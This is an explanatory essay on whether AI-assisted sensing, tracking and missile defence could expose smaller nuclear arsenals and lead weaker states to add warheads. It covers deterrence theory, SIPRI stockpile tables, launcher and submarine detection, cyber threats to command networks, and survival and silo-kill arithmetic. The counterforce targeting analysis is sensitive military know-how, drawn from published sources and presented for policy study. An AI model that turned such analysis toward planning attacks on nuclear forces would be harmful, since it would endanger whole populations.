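# Why AI-driven vulnerability may lead weaker nuclear states to build more warheads

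## What does a state need in order to retaliate after a nuclear attack?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons, which nine states have. The threat is credible only if some of those weapons would survive the attack and still work, so planners have worried since the 1950s about how easily an enemy could find and destroy them. Artificial intelligence has increased that worry, because software that sorts satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals may help a well-equipped state locate missile trucks and submarines that were safe only because nobody could find them. One of the oldest ways for a weaker state to respond is to build more weapons, so that some would survive even an effective attack.

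### Two unequal states

Suppose country A has thousands of warheads, many satellites and plenty of money. Its rival, country B, has 20 missiles with one warhead each, some in underground silos and some on trucks.

A first strike is a nuclear attack by A before B has used any nuclear weapons of its own. A would more likely aim at B's missile silos and trucks, and the bunkers from which its leaders give orders, than at its cities, because attacking the cities would leave B's missiles intact and its leaders with little left to lose. Targeting weapons and command bunkers in this way is called counterforce. A disarming strike destroys so much of B's arsenal that B cannot retaliate effectively. If B can absorb the attack and still inflict damage that A would find unacceptable, B has a second-strike capability, and A has little reason to attack.

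A counterforce attack can destroy most of its targets and still fail to disarm the enemy. If A destroys 15 of the 20 missiles, it may lose five cities to the remaining five. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) complained that strategists had blurred this point. He recalled that when Robert McNamara ran the US Defense Department in the 1960s, a "counterforce capability" meant the ability to reduce an enemy's forces so far that the attacker would reluctantly accept retaliation from the rest.

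In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter complained that Americans were trying to match Soviet bombers and rockets, even though a single outmoded bomb could destroy many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground. Deterrence required "a capability to strike second", which depends less on what a state has before an attack than on what would survive it.

Disarming even a small nuclear power is hard. Daryl Press (2023) gives three physical reasons in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*. Nuclear weapons are small, so the owner can hide them. Each one does enormous damage, so the attacker has to destroy nearly all of them. And missile defences are imperfect, so most of the surviving weapons would get through. According to Waltz, the attacker must also know for certain how many warheads the victim has, where each one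 is, and that none will be moved or fired before the attack lands. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee destroying the rest.

### Hardening, concealment and redundancy

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), name three strategies states use to protect their nuclear arsenals. Hardening means putting weapons behind concrete and steel, such as in reinforced missile silos. Concealment means moving and hiding them, on mobile launchers (trucks that carry and fire a missile) or on ballistic missile submarines. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, even though it controlled the air. Redundancy means having a large and varied force, so that no single attack or technical breakthrough can eliminate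 all of it.

Lieber and Press argue that more accurate missiles are making hardening less effective, and that better sensors and data processing are doing the same to concealment. Redundancy has weakened because the United States and Russia made deep cuts to their arsenals after the Cold War. A government can reverse such cuts on its own, but it has far less control over how well its rival's satellites can find its weapons.

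Having more warheads is a form of redundancy, and it matters most when the other protections fail. If B has 20 missiles and hardening and concealment protect half of them, ten survive an attack by A. If A gets better at finding and hitting missiles, so that only one in ten would survive, B is left with two. To have ten survivors again without better hardening or concealment, B would need 100 missiles, and this would work only if A couldn't enlarge its attack to match.

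The number of warheads is an imperfect measure of redundancy because an attacker counts aim points, the separate targets it must hit. The United Kingdom keeps about 40 warheads on the one submarine it has at sea at any given time, so a rival that found and sank that submarine would destroy all 40. Ten warheads spread across ten trucks give an attacker ten targets, compared with one if they are all on a single missile. Warheads in a storage depot may not add any targets.

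### How likely must retaliation be?

No state has ever tried to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, so nobody knows from experience how much surviving force is enough to deter an attempt. Strategists have argued about this for decades.

Some analysts think a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, believed any leader would recognise in advance that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities was a "catastrophic blunder". *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd 2016) takes that remark as its starting point. Bundy's position is called existential deterrence. As Barnett (2001) summarises it, an attack involves so many uncertainties, from the reliability of the missiles to the chance that the victim fires on warning, that no attacker could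 believe it would succeed completely. Avery Goldstein, whom Press quotes, wrote that nuclear states need not convince an aggressor that retaliation is likely, "only that it is possible".

Waltz suggested that a lesser nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies infer that it had more. McNamara had wanted to be able to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and at least half of Soviet industry, which Waltz thought absurdly high. Waltz reasoned that a country can sensibly start a conventional war if it will probably win, but must be certain of success before attacking a nuclear power. Under this standard, called first-strike uncertainty, the attacker holds back because it cannot be sure of destroying all of its opponent's weapons. John Erath of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended this view more recently, telling the news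 agency Anadolu (2026) that "one nuclear weapon is enough to deter."

Boyd points out that the United States has installed about 1,400 radiation detectors at its own ports and paid for others around the world to stop even one smuggled nuclear bomb. Boyd argues that a government so afraid of a single explosion would be very unlikely to risk a disarming strike that might miss a weapon. This inference is reasonable for peacetime but weaker for a war that is already going badly, when leaders may be choosing between two terrible risks, and Boyd dismisses that difference rather quickly.

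Advocates of a tougher standard, as Press describes their case, argue that deterrence has to hold against the most aggressive enemy in the middle of a crisis, when that enemy may be enraged or desperate. They therefore want assured retaliation, meaning the state is confident that some of its weapons would survive and reach their targets. Wohlstetter, in a reply carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, insisted that a second-strike capability was neither automatic nor easy to get. Payne (2016) holds that the US force must be large and diverse enough to survive a determined first strike "under all conditions". According to a review from Air University Press, Lieber and Press go further in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They reject assured retaliation as too weak and accept only assured destruction, the ability to devastate the attacker's society after absorbing its strongest strike.

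When a state's missiles become more vulnerable, the pressure to build more warheads depends largely on which standard the state chooses. The table shows what happens to country B's 20 missiles as A gets better at finding and hitting them, assuming that each missile's survival is independent of the others'.

| Chance that each missile survives | Chance that at least one of 20 survives | Chance that at least five of 20 survive |
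|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% | 4% |

If each missile had an even chance of surviving, both schools would consider the arsenal large enough. If the chance is one in ten, a government that follows Waltz can leave the arsenal alone, because no sane attacker would accept an 88 percent chance of losing a city. A government that wants to be 95 percent sure that at least five missiles will survive has to build up to 89. These calculations overstate B's chances because they assume that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. If A discovers how B hides its trucks, it may find all of them in the same week, so B needs variety in its arsenal as well as more missiles.

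The disagreement arises partly because an attacker and a victim weigh the same probability differently. An 88 percent chance of retaliation is prohibitive for the attacker, but it leaves the victim with a 12 percent chance of being unable to retaliate, and the victim decides how many missiles to build. So even if Waltz is right about what deters an attack, he could be wrong about what governments will do.

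Press reports that almost all nuclear-armed governments have rejected the relaxed view for their own forces. The exception is China, which long accepted a vulnerable arsenal. The claim is plausible, but Press gives little evidence for it and says only that the smaller powers "seem to agree". Their arsenals suggest that they aim for less than assured destruction on McNamara's scale. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) observe in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that no government outside the United States and Russia currently sees a need for more than a few hundred weapons, although many are adding to what they have.

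### Which states are weaker?

The best public estimates of warhead numbers are in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. The military stockpile is every warhead available for use. Deployed warheads are those in the stockpile that are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The total inventory is the stockpile plus retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

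| State | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Of which deployed, 2026 | Total inventory, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 12 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
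| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **Total** | **9,614** | **9,745** | **4,012** | **12,187** |

All of these figures are approximate, and some are little better than educated guesses. Kristensen and Korda are considerably uncertain about how many warheads China and India have deployed. Most of Russia's apparent increase comes from a reassessment of its shorter-range weapons. North Korea may have enough fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a bomb) for at least 90 warheads, but it has probably assembled fewer. The Federation of American Scientists publishes nearly identical numbers, but Kristensen and colleagues compile those too, so they don't independently confirm these estimates.

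The size of a state's stockpile is a poor guide to whether it is weaker in the sense used here. Weakness depends on which two states are being compared. India has long planned against Pakistan and is now developing missiles that can reach all of China, whose stockpile is three times India's. Weakness also depends on warheads, sensors, AI and money, and a state can be strong in some of these and weak in others. Russia has the largest stockpile in the world, yet Kristensen and Korda report that sanctions, poor industrial performance and the war in Ukraine have hampered its modernisation programme, and that its new heavy missile is more than eight years late. China has about a seventh as many warheads as Russia, but it has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the Pentagon says its early-warning satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds.

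North Korea is behind on every count. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* treats its arsenal as very small and highly vulnerable, and Russia and China as having secure second-strike forces. The weaker state in any pair is the one whose rival has the better chance of finding and destroying its weapons. It usually has fewer warheads too, but a state with a large stockpile could become the weaker one if its sensors, software and budgets fell far enough behind.

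### From vulnerability to more warheads

Vertical proliferation is the growth of arsenals in states that already have nuclear weapons, while horizontal proliferation is when states that did not have them acquire them. There were seven nuclear states, counting India and Israel, when Waltz drew this distinction in 1981, and there are nine now. The world's total inventory is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, but usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025.

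The case that AI will add to that growth rests on a chain of claims:

1. AI, together with better sensors and more accurate weapons, enables a stronger state to find and destroy a larger share of a weaker rival's nuclear weapons.
2. The weaker state's leaders learn of this, or fear it.
3. Those leaders want more certainty of retaliation than their existing force would then give them.
4. They judge that more warheads on more aim points will restore that certainty better than the alternatives, such as hiding weapons more carefully or adopting launch on warning (firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands).
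5. They have the money, fissile material and factories to build the extra weapons, so the arsenal grows.
6. The stronger state answers with more weapons, sensors or defences of its own, and the weaker state's leaders face the same problem again.

Premises 1 to 5 lead to a single round of arsenal growth, and premise 6 turns it into a race. A state's fear that its forces are vulnerable can start this process even if they aren't. Some analysts think that AI will help states hide weapons as much as find them, by generating decoys and false signals, but Press notes that even sceptics of AI expect the operators of nuclear forces to lose confidence that those forces would survive an attack.

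In SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer make a version of the whole argument, writing that AI-enhanced weapons may drive states to expand and diversify their nuclear forces. But they qualify premise 1. Destroying scattered and hardened targets would still take a great deal of firepower, and they expect large, varied arsenals to stay relatively secure while smaller ones become more exposed. Press, who is otherwise pessimistic about vulnerability, disagrees with premise 4 and holds that a careful mix of mobile and hardened weapons can deter without a major expansion.

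A rising warhead count does not by itself show that AI-driven vulnerability is the cause, because governments build warheads for other reasons too. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) records that President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal in March 2026, when several European governments were looking to France and Britain to supplement American nuclear protection. If fear of a disarming strike is the reason, there should be more specific evidence: officials who mention it, growth that follows a rival's advances in finding and hitting weapons, and new warheads spread across many launchers instead of concentrated on a few.

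## How could AI make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy?

A state that wants to disarm a nuclear rival can destroy the rival's weapons, stop the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described these options in a November 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. AI could help with all three. It adds least against missile silos, which never move and appear in ordinary satellite photographs, so an attacker mainly needs accurate warheads. It could add more against missiles on trucks and in submarines, because the attacker has to know where they are at the moment of the attack.

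### Missiles on trucks

The newsletter writer pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers parked in garrison in peacetime, exposed to a surprise attack. The launchers are hard to find in a crisis, when crews drive them out, hide them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud.

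For most of the Cold War, a satellite passed over mobile missiles now and then, and an analyst studied the pictures. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) describes a newer method, "high touch" reconnaissance, in which drones, satellites, tracked phones, security cameras and hacked computers each detect the same launcher repeatedly. No single sensor would be good enough, so AI would have to combine reports from all of them, decide where to look next and pass the launcher's location to a weapon. A radar echo that might be a launcher, a burst of radio traffic nearby and an hour-old drone video of a convoy are each weak evidence, but together they may be enough to act on.

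More recently, Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compared this to the phone apps that American car insurers use to monitor their customers. An insurer can use a car's speed, location and turns to work out whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Launcher crews have habits too, and software trained on them could estimate where a crew will go next. Bracken believes AI and other new technologies already let militaries track and destroy moving targets that nobody could reliably follow until recently.

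Image-recognition software learns what a launcher looks like from labelled photographs, which are easy to get because China parades its launchers through Beijing. Winter-Levy said that the United States probably already collects more imagery and intercepted signals than its analysts can analyze. But cameras need daylight and clear skies, so over land they work about 30 percent of the time. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) examined a year of weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite camera could have seen all four at once less than 1 percent of the time. Continuous tracking therefore needs radar, which works at night and through cloud. One type of radar produces images of the ground, and another detects moving vehicles by a slight shift in the echo's frequency.

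Faster image analysis helps an attacker because it gives a mobile launcher less time to move before a missile arrives. A launcher that can drive at speed v in any direction could, after a time t, be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(vt)², so halving the delay cuts the area to a quarter. If analysts need an hour to find a launcher in the latest images and a missile then takes 25 minutes to arrive, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 10,000 square kilometres. If software cuts the hour to a minute, the area shrinks to about 940 square kilometres. Almost all of the remaining delay is the missile's flight time, which better image analysis cannot shorten.

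The attacker would still have to destroy everything inside the smaller circle. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take between several and a dozen warheads if the launcher is confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if it can choose between roads or drive off them. The attacker could instead send the missile a new target position during its flight. The United States has avoided building missiles that accept such messages, because an enemy might block the messages or even divert the warhead. Existing warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. Better tracking therefore seriously threatens a dispersed force only if the attacker also has warheads to spare or builds new kinds of missile.

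### The cost of tracking launchers from space

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis in nuclear engineering at MIT, examines what it would take to track mobile launchers with radar satellites alone. MacDonald designed several constellations and simulated them under randomly varied conditions to see how often each would detect a launcher. A second model estimated how precisely the attacker would know each launcher's position, and a third placed nuclear explosions side by side to cover the area where the launcher could be. MacDonald then applied these models to attacks on two opponents based on real nuclear forces, one about as strong as the attacker and one weaker, to find out how many satellites the attacker would need.

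The answer was 50 or more, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that the victim could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or that it already had, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much less safe. Lalwani, summarising MacDonald's work on countermeasures, mentioned nets over roads and decoy vehicles. In a crisis, the victim could also attack the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage.

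MacDonald's price looks out of date because small radar satellites now cost far less than the large ones military planners used to consider. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that each extra military radar satellite would cost about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small ones for $5 million to $10 million each, and several competitors expect to pay less than $15 million. But according to Fetter and Sankaran, a small satellite surveys only about a hundredth as much area per orbit as a large one. The table compares the two, assuming that each of MacDonald's 50 satellites would be about as capable as those the Budget Office considered.

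| | Large military satellite (2007 estimate) | Small commercial satellite (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one | about $1 billion | $5 million to $15 million |
| Relative area surveyed per orbit | 100 | 1 |
| Number needed to match 50 large ones | 50 | 5,000 |
| Cost of buying them | $50 billion | $25 billion to $75 billion |

The hardware needed for the same coverage has hardly become cheaper, but launching it has. Putting 5,000 satellites of ICEYE's size into orbit would cost about $640 million at the price of a SpaceX Falcon Heavy flight, compared with almost $28 billion on the Space Shuttle. Mass production could also make the satellites cheaper. SpaceX builds its Starlink communication satellites for about $250,000 each, whereas an Iridium satellite cost about $50 million in the 1990s. If a small radar satellite cost $1 million, 5,000 of them would cost $5 billion, which a rich country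 could easily afford.

AI might also reduce the number of satellites an attacker needs, by learning where launchers usually go so that the attacker can watch fewer places. MacDonald's thesis covers only radar satellites, and Press complains that sceptics too often test each new sensor by itself. American forces hunted Soviet submarines with systems of sensors, after studying the submarines' routes in peacetime and practising following them. Press suspects that American forces now do something similar with mobile missiles. So the cost that MacDonald calculated is no longer a dependable barrier. The finding about countermeasures has held up better, because cheaper satellites are no better at seeing through a net or recognising a decoy.

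### Decoys and false alarms

Even very accurate software would mistake many ordinary trucks for launchers because there are so many trucks on the road. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that, in a country with about a million other vehicles for each launcher, a program that mistook only 0.01 percent of them for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. An attacker that needed several warheads for every target would not have enough to fire at them all.

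A state can deliberately make its launchers harder to identify. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle outwardly identical to a common articulated lorry. Soviet roads had hundreds of thousands of these lorries, and even the sharpest satellite photograph could not have shown which ones carried missiles. Generative AI could make radio signals similarly hard to tell apart by producing convincing fake transmissions for hundreds of cheap transmitters. Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Lalwani cited, argues that AI may improve military deception enough to cancel out its benefits to surveillance.

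Image-recognition software also has weaknesses. Researchers have made changes to images that are too slight for a person to notice but cause a program to misclassify them. An altered image that fools one program often fools others, so the targeted state could develop these changes on its own software without seeing the attacker's. Researchers have proposed many defences, but at a 2020 conference one team showed that it could defeat 13 of them.

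In a US Air Force experiment, a target-recognition program was trained on pictures of a single missile taken from an oblique angle, then had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 percent.

That experiment dates from 2021 or earlier, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. Fetter and Sankaran also expected the cost of computing to slow AI's progress, but it hasn't. Press replies to the sceptics that early programs were easy to fool, but that machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noise and improves with more data. *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets*, a Cipher Brief article about ships, points out that when radar and optical satellites work together, a ship has to deceive both at once.

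Even a better model would not solve every problem, because a sensible government keeps its best decoys and disguises for wartime, so its enemy has no pictures of them to train the model on. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles unexpectedly broke up as they came down, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers needed eleven software changes to get it working against them. They had time to do this because the war lasted for weeks, but a disarming strike would have to work the first time.

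### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help by combining data from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites to pick up faint signals that a human operator would miss. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a US Navy project, Task Force Ocean, that set out to collect data on the oceans and train software to track targets better than people can. The article suggests placing networks of sensors in narrow passages such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US military's research agency has tested a long-range underwater drone, Manta Ray, that might one day help follow submarines.

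The more dramatic claims about finding submarines concern satellites and lasers. A submarine moving fast near the surface raises waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of 5 knots, a submarine makes no detectable waves. Fetter and Sankaran cite a study of an underwater laser detector that would exploit quantum effects. It could detect a target 70 metres further away than an ordinary laser of the same very low power could, but using a stronger ordinary laser would be much easier.

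Magnetic detection is more promising, but it works only at short range. A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and ordinary instruments can detect this from a few hundred metres away. A quantum sensor at the theoretical limit of sensitivity might detect it from 10 kilometres. An American ballistic missile submarine can reach targets in Russia from anywhere in nearly 300 million square kilometres of ocean. With sensors that worked at 5 kilometres, searching that area once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones in constant flight, or 100,000 underwater ones. AI can extract more information from a weak signal, but only if a sensor is close enough to receive it.

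These figures apply to the United States, the strongest naval power, with open ocean on both coasts. Weaker states have much less room to hide. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow straits to reach the Atlantic, and they were noisier than American ones. Press writes that in some periods of the Cold War the United States was following every Soviet submarine at sea, and that Moscow often did not know how vulnerable its submarines were. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was better at tracking them than most people realise, but says it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

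Russian and Chinese submarines now generally stay nearer home, where their navies can protect them with underwater sensors. This makes them safer from intruders but also reduces the area an enemy has to search. Tom Stefanick, another analyst Winter-Levy cited, expects ballistic missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. That seems right for the American fleet, but it is less certain for a country with only one or two submarines at sea, because one lucky detection could expose half or all of them.

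### Command networks

An attacker could try to prevent a launch order from being given or received instead of attacking the missiles themselves. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, bunkers and radio links, and every other nuclear state has a smaller equivalent. AI might help an attacker find mobile command posts, but Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. AI that is good at finding software flaws could let the attacker disable an early-warning system or delay an order. Even a short delay might give the attacker time to destroy more launchers and submarines.

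In the 1990s the US Defense Department discovered an electronic back door that could have let an outsider send launch orders to American submarines. As Russia prepared to invade Ukraine in 2022, its hackers disabled satellite modems made by the American company ViaSat, hoping to cripple Ukrainian command, but the Ukrainians kept fighting. Fetter and Sankaran note that no attack as sophisticated followed during the war, which suggests that such attacks may work only once, when nobody expects them.

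An attacker would also find it very hard to know in advance whether a cyberattack on nuclear command would succeed. The attacker cannot test it on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war, and a simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system. The victim can use AI to find and fix the flaws the attack would exploit. Some countries have also prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed a system known as Dead Hand to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead.

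Building more warheads would do little to counter an attack on the command network, because extra missiles are no use if the order to fire can't reach them. A government that fears such an attack has more reason to add radio links or to let officers in the field decide when to launch. Letting officers decide makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence works badly against a large attack, but a successful first strike would leave only a small one to stop. The United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale. If a weaker state launched 50 missiles, at least six would face no interceptor. If a first strike left that state only five missiles, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each and would have about a 99 percent chance of stopping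 all five, assuming that the interceptors fail independently.

Decoys change that result. If each of the five missiles released four decoys that defenders could not tell from the warhead, there would be 25 objects to hit and fewer than two interceptors for each. The chance of at least one warhead getting through would rise to almost 80 percent. AI could therefore make the biggest difference by telling warheads from decoys. To do this, it would need data on how an enemy's decoys appear to radar and heat sensors, and the enemy has good reason to hide that data or falsify it during missile tests.

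Press is more impressed by recent progress in missile defence, much of which has little to do with AI. New materials have made American naval radars about 35 times more sensitive, so a few ships could defend an area the size of the United States. The longer warning lets defenders fire once, check whether they hit, and fire again. Press thinks that defences, though still imperfect, could for the first time realistically "mop up" the few weapons left after a disarming strike.

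The Trump administration's planned missile shield, Golden Dome, would include interceptors in orbit, which could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release any decoys. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate that such a system would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars upfront. Interceptors in low orbits eventually fall back to Earth, so the government would have to keep replacing them. Russia and China could also develop effective countermeasures without much difficulty. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which both countries are developing, already get around part of the existing system. They fly at 40 to 50 kilometres, and the interceptors that defend large areas of the United States cannot hit anything below 100 kilometres.

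A smaller power such as North Korea has fewer of these options. Its territory is small enough that interceptors might get close to its missiles just after launch, and it has fewer missiles with which to overwhelm a defence.

### Doing everything at once

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible, but the requirements it lists are daunting. The attacker would have to keep the victim from launching on warning, and find and destroy every submarine and every dispersed launcher. It would have to do all of this within minutes or hours, without being able to rehearse the whole operation beforehand. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of success at each of four independent tasks would still fail at least one of them about one time in five.

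Largely for this reason, Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. They expect targeted states to respond to each improvement in surveillance, often with simple measures such as netting, decoys and faster trucks, which don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani asked what a president would do if an AI system reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on its report.

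Two things weaken this conclusion. First, it depends on the victim having time to adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that if AI improves faster than a rival can respond, the rival's forces could be exposed for dangerous periods, although armed forces usually take much longer to adopt a technology than companies take to invent it. Second, some governments would settle for less than complete success. The United States has long aimed to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, and for that purpose losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A capability that could destroy 90 percent of an enemy's missiles would be worth having even if it could never justify a surprise attack.

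Press and Bracken are more pessimistic, but they disagree with the sceptics less than it first appears. Press mainly claims that change favours the side doing the hunting, which does not rule out a force that would survive. Bracken expects every improvement to lead to some countermeasure. The sceptics argue more convincingly that no one could soon disarm Russia or China, but the pessimists have a good argument that surviving will take more effort and money than it used to. A state with a few dozen missiles and no submarines at sea could be at risk of being disarmed much sooner.

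### Fearing what nobody can measure

The weaker state's leaders have to judge how vulnerable their forces are with much less information than they would like. During the Cold War, states could use satellites to count an enemy's missiles, though with difficulty, but a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't reveal what the software inside can do. Winter-Levy said that rivals would notice if the United States filled the ocean with sensors, but might never learn that it had found a much better way to analyse the data it already collects. Press doubts that even the Russian and Chinese governments know how likely their forces are to survive.

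This uncertainty can lead governments to overestimate or underestimate the threat. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that new technologies often go through "hype periods", when people think they work better than they do. Its main concern is overconfident users, but exaggerated claims can also frighten rivals. Bracken, by contrast, thought in 2020 that Pakistan and North Korea had been slow to see how better tracking threatened their small arsenals. He expected them to understand the danger eventually, and named building up nuclear forces as one way to offset it.

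Serious doubts about whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack may be enough to make a state build more warheads. Fetter and Sankaran believe that a capable state should be able to defeat constant surveillance with camouflage, concealment and deception, but they are unsure whether governments will trust these measures enough to forgo a build-up.

Suppose country B's generals think there is a one-in-five chance that A will be able to follow all of their trucks within ten years. If new missiles, warheads and fissile material take most of that time to produce, B cannot wait to see whether A succeeds. It may start building now, and it would have the extra missiles even if A's tracking programme failed.

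## How many more warheads does a vulnerable state need?

If country B's generals decide to build more missiles, they have to work out how many. They can start from the number of warheads they want to land on A after A has struck first, and work backwards. Assume for now that each missile carries one warhead. On average,

arriving warheads = N × s × r × (1 − d)

N is the number of warheads B holds before the attack, and s is the share that survive it. The reliability, r, is the chance that a surviving warhead reaches its target and explodes if nobody interferes with it, and d is the share that A's missile defences stop. According to the Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, US Strategic Command, which operates American nuclear forces, also defines reliability "excluding the effects of enemy action".

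Suppose B wants ten warheads to reach their targets and 80 percent of its surviving warheads would work. B then needs N = 10 ÷ (s × 0.8 × (1 − d)) warheads.

| Share of warheads that survive | Needed if A has no defence | Needed if A's defence stops half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 10% | 125 | 250 |
| 2% | 625 | 1,250 |

If only 2 percent of its warheads survived, B would need slightly more than China's entire stockpile of 620 to land ten, even with no defence to overcome.

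The number of warheads B needs rises slowly at first and then very quickly as the share that would survive falls. If that share falls from 50 to 40 percent, B needs about six more warheads, but if it falls from 20 to 10 percent, B needs about 62 more. The same improvement in A's satellites or software could therefore matter much more to a state whose weapons are already exposed than to one that hides them well.

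The effects of losses before launch and losses in flight also multiply together. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* argues that precise conventional weapons and missile defences together shrink the margin that deterrence has depended on. If conventional strikes cut B's survival share from 50 to 25 percent, B needs 50 warheads instead of 25. If A also builds a defence that stops half of what B launches, B needs 100.

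### From averages to confidence

With 25 warheads and a 50 percent survival share, an average of ten would arrive, but there is about a 42 percent chance that fewer than ten would. A government that wants assured retaliation therefore has to consider how likely a given result is, as well as the average.

Each warhead has a chance p = s × r × (1 − d) of arriving. If each arrives or fails independently of the others, the chance that none of N warheads arrives is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

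If half of B's warheads survive, 80 percent of those work and A has no defence, the chance that a given warhead arrives, p, is 0.4. B then needs six warheads for a 95 percent chance of landing at least one. If only a tenth survive and a defence stops half of those that work, p is 0.04 and B needs 74. When p is small, the number needed is about three divided by p, because 95 percent confidence in at least one arrival requires enough warheads for about three to arrive on average.

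The next table compares three goals, again with 80 percent reliability.

| Situation | 95% chance that at least one arrives | Ten arrive on average | 95% chance that at least ten arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% survive, no defence | 6 | 25 | 36 |
| 10% survive, no defence | 36 | 125 | about 190 |
| 10% survive, defence stops half | 74 | 250 | about 390 |
| 2% survive, no defence | 186 | 625 | about 980 |

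If A had no defence, a state with 60 warheads, about as many as North Korea has, could lose 90 percent of them and still be confident of landing one. To be equally confident of landing ten, it would have to more than triple its arsenal.

### How accuracy changes the odds for a silo

These survival shares are invented. For missile silos, analysts can calculate them from published estimates, although AI adds least there.

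Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the target in which half of its warheads would land. They then estimate the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the silo. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula for one warhead that works properly:

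chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

If the lethal radius and the CEP are both 200 metres, a warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. Halving the CEP to 100 metres raises the chance to 94 percent. Explosive power matters less than accuracy, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of explosive power. Press points out that when the CEP halves, a warhead with an eighth of the explosive power is just as likely to destroy the target.

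Press puts the CEP of the most advanced American ballistic missile at 183 metres in the mid-1980s. By 2010 the CEP was between 90 and 120 metres. New fuzes, which adjust the height at which a warhead explodes, have since made American missiles about as effective as if they landed within 60 metres. Submarine-launched missiles improved the most. Lieber and Press estimate in their Belfer Center brief that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now.

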